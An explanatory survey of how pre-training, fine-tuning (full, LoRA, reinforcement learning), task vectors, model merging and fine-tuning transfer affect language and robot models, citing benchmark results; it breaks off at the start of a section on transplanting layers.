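How much earlier training appears to help depends heavily on the test. In *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a model that started from an existing model's weights but had no pre-training on robot data succeeded in 94.7% of trials on the LIBERO benchmark, which left little room for improvement. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder version, it succeeded in only 57.2%, and robot pre-training raised this to 93.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

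Many teams now pre-train on videos of people using their hands, which are easier to collect than robot data. In *EgoScale* (2026), robots performed steadily better after fine-tuning as pre-training video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. *EgoStudy* (2026) kept the amount of robot data fixed and found that more human data raised success rates.

Other results are less regular. *UniWAM* (2026) combined equal amounts of human video and robot data, and the video began to help only at about 1,000 hours of robot data. With less, differences between human hands and robots seemed to interfere. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) used video labelled with hand movements, and success on three real tasks rose from 55% with no video to 75% with 3,000 hours, then fell to 55% with 5,000. With labels that a model had learned to extract from the video instead, success rose throughout and reached 85%. Each figure comes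 from only 60 trials, but the choice of labels seems to matter as much as the amount of video.

Robot models trained from scratch can also overtake pre-trained ones with little data. In *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (2026), a model pre-trained on artificial data did better on small datasets, but on some robot tasks a model trained from scratch overtook it after as few as 1,000 to 5,000 examples. The paper presents this as an initial finding. The review *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that pre-training followed by fine-tuning brings consistent gains, but warns that controlled studies are still rare.

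The largest experiment comes from Generalist, a company with a product to promote. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes models pre-trained on 270,000 hours of recorded physical work. Those with a billion weights soon stopped improving as pre-training continued, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept getting better. Generalist calls the small models' plateau ossification, but it uses the term more loosely than Hernandez and colleagues do, since it didn't compare those models with ones trained from scratch on the new task alone.

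More pre-training also raised success rates on real robots after fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of task data. Generalist fits the error after fine-tuning with a formula that falls towards zero as pre-training grows and has no term for a transfer gap. A good fit over the measured range doesn't show that the gap is zero, and Generalist's best results, up to 99% success, needed more than 550 hours of task data in addition to pre-training.

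Robot developers have usually started from models trained on images and text. Generalist's *beyond world models* treats this starting point as a crutch and says the company trained its next model, GEN-1, from scratch on physical data. Few other developers could do the same, because they would need a comparable collection of recordings.

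## What fine-tuning adds to a model

When fine-tuning on a thousand good examples makes a pre-trained model much better at reasoning, it may mostly be teaching the model to use abilities it already had. If so, anyone who copies a base model needs only a little training to bring those abilities out.

### Training every weight

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers. The training program computes the loss on each token of an answer, as in pre-training, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely.

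Reinforcement learning needs prompts and a way to score answers, but no example answers. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model answer each problem several times and then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

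If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than the rest, and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training therefore works only on problems the model already solves sometimes.

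Both methods produce a complete new set of weights, as large as the original. Training also needs memory for the optimiser state, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model. A developer who wants a hundred specialised versions has to store a hundred full-size files. (Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, which matters most once its weights are public.)

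### LoRA and adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

W' = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. In the simplest case, B is a single column and A a single row. Multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 0, 5) gives a grid of nine numbers:

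| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 15 |

Six numbers determine all nine numbers in the grid, but every row has to be a multiple of the same row. A grid like this has rank 1. Adding 16 such grids together gives a matrix of rank 16 at most. That matrix can represent more complicated changes than a single rank-1 grid can, but still far fewer than if every number could be chosen freely.

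For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. At the start, A is random and B is all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. In practice, developers also multiply BA by a constant.

The trained A and B matrices make up an adapter. The software can run it without ever building the full matrix BA, because

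W'x = Wx + B(Ax)

for any input x. A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B turns those 16 back into 4,096. This adds 131,072 multiplications to the 16.8 million that W needs.

Many adapters can therefore share one base model. When requests from different users arrive together, the server computes Wx for all of them with the same W, then adds each user's B(Ax). For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a rank-16 adapter on every layer has about 44 million weights, or 88 megabytes at two bytes each. A hundred of these adapters and one base model need about 25 gigabytes, compared with 1.6 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An adapter is also quick to send to another machine that already has the base model, but it works only with the base model it was trained on unless somebody converts it.

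A developer who needs only one version can add BA to W permanently. This removes the extra computation but gives a full-size file again.

Training an adapter also takes less computation. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does three calculations of about equal size. It computes the output, passes the error signal back through the matrix, and works out how to change each weight. LoRA keeps the first two and replaces the third with a much smaller calculation. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA needs 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning.

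### When an adapter is enough

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and trying many learning rates for each. On datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank adapters reduced the loss about as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first, then learned more slowly once they seemed to reach their capacity.

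The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. To get these results, adapters also had to cover the large feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Many earlier projects had adapted only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million, so its size didn't explain the gap. LoRA also lost more performance than full fine-tuning when batches of training examples were large, and raising the rank didn't help.

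LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning when there is too much to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompts with responses or about 20 billion tokens of continued pre-training. Models trained with LoRA improved less in these subjects but also lost less of their existing knowledge.

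A rough calculation shows why 20 billion tokens would be too many for an adapter. Thinking Machines estimates that typical text holds about 1 bit of information per token for a trained model, and cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At those rates, memorising 20 billion tokens would take about 10 billion weights, roughly 14 times the 700 million in even a rank-256 adapter for the Llama model. This overstates the need, because a model can learn useful patterns without memorising every token, but the gap is still large.

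Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity than supervised fine-tuning, because a reward indicates only whether a whole answer was right, while a supervised example can provide information at every token. In Thinking Machines' experiments on mathematics, even rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. One experiment had about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. If each reward gives the model one bit of information, the whole run supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the Llama model has 3 million weights.

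### Measuring what a model can reach

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, it may only be making the model's existing good answers more common. An ordinary accuracy score can't settle this, because accuracy rises whether the model learns to solve new problems or gets more consistent on old ones. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

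pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 99.4%. Reinforcement learning might raise the success rate to 90% on one problem and lower it to zero on the other. The average pass@1 would rise to 45%, while the average pass@256 would fall to 50%. The trained model would be far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it could solve only one of the two problems.

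Researchers usually estimate pass@k by generating n answers, where n is at least k, counting the correct ones, and calculating the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one correct one. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs include it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model on mathematics, and other models on programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained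 version after 128 attempts.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 steps, the model solved almost three times as many problems at the first attempt but about 43 fewer within 256 attempts. That drop was much smaller on MATH500, an easier benchmark, where the share of problems solved within 256 attempts went from 96.2% to 95.4%. The drop also depended on the training method. Of six reinforcement learning algorithms compared on the harder problems, three matched or slightly beat the base model's 69.1%.

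With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right answer without solving the problem. The team therefore took the hardest questions the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program must pass a series of tests.

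In the AIME 2024 competition, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved the same 19 plus 4 more. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training didn't create new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked answers solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given.

Other papers report similar results. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves, while making it lose access to other correct solutions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence because the test had only 30 problems, so it reflects a single problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that losing rare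 solutions matters in practice because extra attempts help most on problems the model rarely solves.

### Evidence that training can add something

One reply is that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. ProRL (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 3,000 steps. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL's training data as a mix of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. *AuXSpec* (2026) cites ProRL's finding that long training makes the most new problems solvable where the starting model is weak. That could explain why Yue and colleagues found so few newly solvable problems in mathematics, where Qwen models start out strong.

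*AuXSpec*'s own results are a clearer counterexample. Its model, which has 27 billion weights, writes formal specifications of what a program should do. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 85.7% of about 300 problems within 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 96.3%. The later model solved 33 problems that the earlier one didn't, and failed on only one that the earlier one solved. It did better with 8 attempts than the earlier model did with 256. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the later model had few problems left to solve.

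Yue and colleagues had suggested that training might add more if a model could act repeatedly and respond to the results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this with several models of 4 to 8 billion weights, on tasks including programming over several turns and a simple navigation game. With three training algorithms, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

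*KARL* (2026) makes a similar claim about search agents based on the model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. But training could produce this result without enabling the model to solve any new problems, for example by raising its success rate on every problem from 5% to 34%. Sixteen attempts are also too few to compare with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed many more to catch up with the trained ones.

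Failing a problem 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, because a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any language model gives every correct answer some probability, however small, so the practical question is what a model can solve with the computation available. After 1,000 steps of training with the paper's new algorithm, Qwen3-4B-Base solved every AIME 2025 problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained version could solve, and three more. The base and GRPO-trained models also gave the new model's answers a low probability, whereas the base model in Yue and colleagues' study gave its trained version's answers a fairly high one.

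A total can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, but as training went on, the model became unable to solve more and more of the problems it used to solve. A model whose pass@256 is falling may therefore still have learned something new.

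### How old steps could make a new skill

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. Raising the per-step rate to 95% raises the overall rate to 36%. The model has only become more reliable at steps it already knew, but it can now solve a problem it almost always failed before.

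*Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. A 4-billion-weight model trained on pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The skill therefore carried over to longer chains than the model had practised. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show how many of the chains the model given ordinary training could have solved in hundreds of attempts.

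When a model never succeeds at a problem, a teacher can help it start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds the problems at or beyond the model's limit, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The new methods came from the teacher, and this agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for models trained on a stronger model's answers.

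Studies of the models' internal workings are also divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed which outputs a model tended to produce but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training mostly strengthened existing patterns of activity related to reasoning, but identified 13 that seemed to first appear during training.

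### How much of the model changes

If fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, a small change to the weights might be enough. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights hadn't changed. The share was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

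The team then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well as the originals on every test, and over 90% of their weights ended up with the same values as in the originals. This doesn't make training cheaper yet, because finding which weights to update required a full run first.

Supervised fine-tuning usually changes more of a model's weights than reinforcement learning does, and the difference seems to come mainly from the data. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised training to fine-tune a Qwen model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Training on answers that a model was already likely to produce requires little change to its weights.

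The share of unchanged weights also depends on how researchers count. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0005 could move by two steps in the 16-bit BF16 format and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues applied a stricter test to a different set of models and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged. The two ProRL models they examined were at the low end, with more than 60% of their weights changed.

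Many of the remaining weights probably received updates too small to survive rounding. This is also why about 99% of weights stay the same in any single step, as Miahi and Belilovsky found. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent stability disappeared. However, rounding doesn't explain everything, because separate runs from the same base model changed many of the same weights, even with different data and algorithms.

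Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked instead how few numbers training has to choose. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds its changes from the strongest patterns already in each weight matrix, combined with fixed random numbers. Training sets only how much of each change to apply, and all the layers can share the same settings. The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on difficult mathematics problems:

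| Numbers trained | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training just thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes, gave about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning. A method for solving competition problems can't fit in 26 bytes, so nearly all of it must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training may mainly have changed the model's style, for example by making its answers longer.

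In a separate experiment on GSM8K alone, training 13 numbers brought the same model to 91% with reinforcement learning but only 83% with supervised training. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives the model's score before this training as 76% for this experiment and 88.2% in the table.

These 13 numbers change weights throughout the network, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in only a minority of weights. Those changes had almost the highest possible rank, so a low-rank adapter couldn't reproduce them exactly. Yet rank-1 adapters work just as well, which suggests that very different weight changes can bring out the same ability.

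Llama models improved much less than Qwen models with tiny updates, and needed about ten times as many trained numbers to do equally well. Qwen's pre-training included data that improves mathematical ability, and may have included problems very similar to those in the tests. Yue and colleagues also relied mostly on Qwen models for mathematics. Both studies may therefore make fine-tuning seem to draw more on what the base model has already learned than it would in a subject that pre-training covered less.

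### Facts and skills that pre-training left out

None of this shows that tiny updates can teach a model facts it has never seen. Suppose a company wants a model to know a six-digit code that appears nowhere in its training data. A model guessing at random would be right once in a million attempts, so reinforcement learning with eight attempts per step would need about 125,000 steps on average before the first reward. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the code directly, but the update still needs room to store it, and 26 bytes would hold only about ten such codes even if no space were wasted. As with Barnett's fictional encyclopedia, facts like these have to come from data that contains them.

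It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning has added a skill than a fact, because a model can sometimes build a new skill from parts it already has. Most of these experiments tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, so they provide little evidence about skills whose parts the model also lacks.

Reinforcement learning can create skills from nothing in other settings, as it did for OpenAI's Dota 2 agents. Yue and colleagues argue that language is harder to explore because there are so many possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵² possible ten-token answers, and a model that sampled them at random would almost never earn a reward. Pre-training makes the search possible by steering the model towards sensible answers, but it also makes the model unlikely to produce anything very different from what it has learned.

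## Moving a learned skill from one model to another without training

Anyone who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract the old weights from the new ones and add the difference to a different model. Sometimes that model gains the skill learned in fine-tuning without any training of its own, but sometimes it gains nothing and loses abilities it already had.

### Adding and subtracting skills

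The difference between the two sets of weights is a task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, listed in a fixed order. To give the skill to another model, a developer computes

θ_new = θ_target + λτ

where λ controls the strength of the change. The new model has the same size and speed as the target.

Suppose a network calculates taxi fares using two weights, 2 euros per kilometre and 0.5 euros per minute, and fine-tuning on night rides changes them to 2.6 and 0.5. The task vector is the change in the weights, (0.6, 0). Adding it to another city's network, with weights of 3 and 0.4, gives a night tariff of 3.6 and 0.4. This is correct only if the second city also charges 60 cents extra per kilometre at night.

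Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on CLIP, an image model, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned separate copies on eight tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and chose λ by testing on held-out examples. Adding the vectors for two tasks to the original model gave, on average, 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy. With all eight vectors, the best version reached 91.2%, in one file instead of eight.

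Subtracting a task's vector makes a model worse at that task. In the largest CLIP model tested, this cut average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Training the model to get the tasks wrong removed the skills more thoroughly, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

The team also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced the share only to 1.8%.

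Vectors can partly replace missing data too. To judge whether Yelp reviews were positive without any labelled Yelp reviews, Ilharco and colleagues combined three other vectors:

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

With a small language model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews. With a larger model, the gain was only 0.1 points, because the Amazon version already scored 95.0%.

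### How merged skills interfere

The simplest way to merge several fine-tuned models is to average their weights. If *n* models come from the same base, the average is

θ_base + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) ÷ n

so averaging eight models applies each skill at an eighth of its full strength. Adding the vectors at a higher strength avoids this, but they may then pull the same weight in different directions. If one skill needs a weight to rise by 0.4 and another needs it to fall by 0.3, the sum raises it by 0.1, which suits neither.

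Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal, meaning they pointed in largely unrelated directions. They suspect this keeps interference low. Vectors for similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, overlapped more. High learning rates during fine-tuning harmed the merged models more than the individual ones.

Orthogonal vectors can still interfere. In the taxi network, a change to the price per kilometre is orthogonal to a change to the price per minute, but almost every ride has both a distance and a duration, so both changes affect its fare. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) argues that merging requires weight disentanglement, in which each vector changes the model's behaviour only on inputs from its own task. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of CLIP increased disentanglement and gave better merged models. *Escaping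 Optimization Stagnation* (2025) says a merged model would ideally be as good as the separate specialists, but finds that current ways of combining vectors fall short of the method's potential.

### Why unrelated models don't mix

All of these vectors came from copies of one pre-trained model. A tiny network shows what can go wrong when models don't share a starting point. It has one input, *x*, and two hidden units. The first unit multiplies *x* by 1, the second by −1, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network then multiplies the first unit's output by 1 and the second's by −1, and adds the results. For an input of 3, the units output 3 and 0, so the network outputs 3. For −3, they output 0 and 3, so the network outputs −3. The network always returns its input, so f(x) = x.

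Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes nothing about this function. Averaging the two versions destroys it.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 | −3 |
| Units swapped | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| Average of the two | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Task vectors fail for the same reason. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the original network to double positive inputs by raising its first output weight from 1 to 2. Adding that change to the swapped network raises its first output weight from −1 to 0. It still returns 3 for an input of 3, so it hasn't gained the skill, and it now wrongly returns 0 for −3, which it handled correctly before.

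Large networks have an enormous number of equivalent orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for the image network ResNet-50. Nothing makes separate training runs settle on the same ordering, but fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to alter it.

### Matching the units first

Someone who wants to merge two separately trained networks can first reorder the units of one to match the other. Ainsworth and colleagues tested three ways to find the right order:

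- Run both networks on the same data and pair the units that respond most similarly.
- Pair the units with the most similar weights, which requires no data. Reordering one layer also affects the next, so the program improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.
- Use a training loop to search for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. This gave the best results but took far more computation.

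In the tiny example, the second method would swap the units back, and averaging would then do no harm.

To measure success, the team mixed the two networks' weights in proportions ranging from all of one to all of the other, and recorded the highest loss of any mixture. They then subtracted the average loss of the two original networks to get the loss barrier. If both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.3.

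All three methods removed the barrier for networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, matching by weights removed it for ResNets with extra-wide layers but not for those of normal width. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would do better there too.

A merged network may not have both parents' skills, even if the loss barrier between the parents is low. In one experiment, researchers trained two networks on different mixtures of the classes in CIFAR-100, then matched and averaged them. The merged network had a lower loss on all the classes than either parent, but it wasn't more accurate than both, and it did worse than a network trained on all the data.

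Reordering also can't connect every pair of networks. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair for which no order works, and they couldn't find a good match between networks early in training. Merging more than two networks is harder. Ainsworth and colleagues' method matches each network to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network. The paper proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one.

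### Carrying fine-tuning over to a new version

Developers often release a new version of a base model with the same architecture. A company that fine-tuned the old version would like to keep its work without repeating the training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this on two versions of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama model in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 base model from those of its Instruct version, which Meta had post-trained to follow instructions, and added the difference to the weights of the Llama 3.1 base model.

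| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the 3.0 vector | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.0 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| ARC-C, school science | 79.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| GPQA, advanced science | 21.9% | 32.6% | 31.3% | 31.5% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 66.8% | 65.1% | 72.9% | 64.9% |
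| IFEval, following instructions | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 76.6% |

The vector turned a base model into a usable assistant that slightly beat Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct on two of the six tests but trailed it by 20 points on MATH. The assistant scored within 1.3 points of the old Llama 3.0 Instruct on every test except IFEval, so someone who already had that model would have gained little from the newer base.

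The transfer also works from a newer version to an older one. Adding the 3.1 vector to the Llama 3.0 base model gave 44.7% on MATH, far above the 28.8% of Llama 3.0 Instruct. Much of Llama 3.1 Instruct's advantage in mathematics therefore seems to come from better post-training and can be transferred between versions. On GPQA, the same transfer gave only 25.9%, below Llama 3.0 Instruct's 31.5%.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages and moved the changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the score rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. In Sinhala it fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct. The baseline was Llama 3.1 Instruct as Meta released it, not a version fine-tuned on the same examples.

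To find out how similar two versions have to be, the team used five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and then added the resulting vectors to the other checkpoints. The final checkpoint gave these results on GSM8K:

| Change to the final checkpoint | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Vector from 300,000 steps into the main stage | 19.6% |
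| Vector from 600,000 steps into the main stage | 17.3% |
| Vector from the end of the main stage | 70.3% |
| Vector from midway through the last, short stage | 77.1% |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5% |

A vector from a nearby checkpoint worked better than fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly, but vectors from much earlier checkpoints ruined its ability to do mathematics. A common origin is therefore not enough for the transfer to work if the models have since become too different.

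Transfers between the early checkpoints helped less. The checkpoint from the end of the main stage scored 24.4% on its own, 39.8% with the best vector from another checkpoint, and 60.4% after its own fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model must be fairly capable to make good use of a transferred vector. But the two strongest checkpoints were only 6,000 training steps apart, while the early ones were about 300,000, so the larger gap could explain part of the difference.

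A transfer that lowers a model's score can still be a good starting point for training. Adding the vector cut the final checkpoint's score to 19.6%, but further fine-tuning raised it to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for fine-tuning without a transfer. Some of this advantage may come from extra training, because the vector came from an earlier round of training on the same examples.

### Making adapters that survive an update

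The same problem arises with LoRA adapters. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained adapters for mathematics and code on Qwen2-7B and moved them to its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. It compared direct transfer with its own method, Trans-PEFT, and with training new adapters on the new model.

| Adapter used with Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | Average |
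|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old adapter, moved directly | 40.0% | 32.1% | 75.6% | 69.8% | 54.4% |
| Old adapter, trained with Trans-PEFT | 84.6% | 47.7% | 79.3% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
| New adapter, trained on Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% | 49.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 70.3% |

Direct transfer did serious damage in mathematics but hardly any in code. When Gu and colleagues compared the two versions after fine-tuning on mathematics, the attention layers behaved similarly, but the feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of a model's knowledge, did not. If an adapter relies on particular patterns in the old feed-forward layers, those patterns will be missing from the new model.

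Trans-PEFT discourages the adapter from relying on the feed-forward layers. While the adapter trains on the old model, Trans-PEFT randomly switches off some feed-forward units and sometimes skips a whole feed-forward layer. The adapter then has to depend more on the attention layers, which change less when the model is updated.

With another model family, InternLM, average accuracy was 46.8% after direct transfer, 61.0% with Trans-PEFT and 61.7% with a new adapter. Trans-PEFT still did worse than a new adapter on some tasks. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it reached 63.3% on the new Qwen model, while a new adapter reached 72.6%. Developers also have to use Trans-PEFT before the update arrives, because they can't apply it to an ordinary adapter afterwards.

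### Transfer between models of different sizes

A task vector has one number for each weight in the model it came from, so one from a model with 4 billion weights can't be added to a model with 14 billion. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by working with activations, the numbers a network's units produce for a particular input.

The method, UNLOCK, first runs the small model with and without the skill on the same questions and averages the difference in activations at each layer to get a direction for the skill. It then runs the small and large base models on the same questions, reduces each model's activations to a few main patterns, and finds the linear formula that best converts the small model's patterns into the large model's. It uses this formula to translate the skill's direction and adds the result to the large model's activations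 as it answers. The large model's weights never change, so a copy of its file wouldn't include the skill.

The team first moved step-by-step reasoning from Qwen1.5-14B to Qwen1.5-7B, which raised the smaller model's MATH score from 8.0% to 20.1%. When asked to reason step by step, without the transfer, the 7B model scored 17.9% and its post-trained version scored 18.2%. On GSM8K, asking worked better than the transfer (64.4% compared with 56.0%).

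For mathematical skill, the team took the difference between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B and applied it to the 14-billion-weight base model. Accuracy on AGIEval Math rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of the post-trained 14B model. However, this comparison makes the method look better than it is. The post-trained 4B model scored 75.6% and beat the post-trained 14B model on all four mathematics tests, which suggests that the test conditions didn't suit the larger model. With Ministral-3, the best transfer from the 3B model to the 8B model raised the score only from 50.7% to 54.0%, while ordinary post-training raised it to 70.6%.

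The target also has to be capable of the skill. A direction from Gemma-2-2B raised the GSM8K score of Gemma-2-9B from 3.0% to 60.1%, but a direction from the 9B model raised the 2B model's score only from 5.8% to 9.5%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning gave similar scores, 66.6% for the 9B model and 13.3% for the 2B model. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK, like prompting, can only bring out abilities the target model already has.

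### Transplanting layers

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (*Beyond Learning*, 2026) copied whole weight matrices from one model into another, choosing those whose activations differed most between the two. They tested this on 50 mathematics problems with two pairs of small models: Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B.

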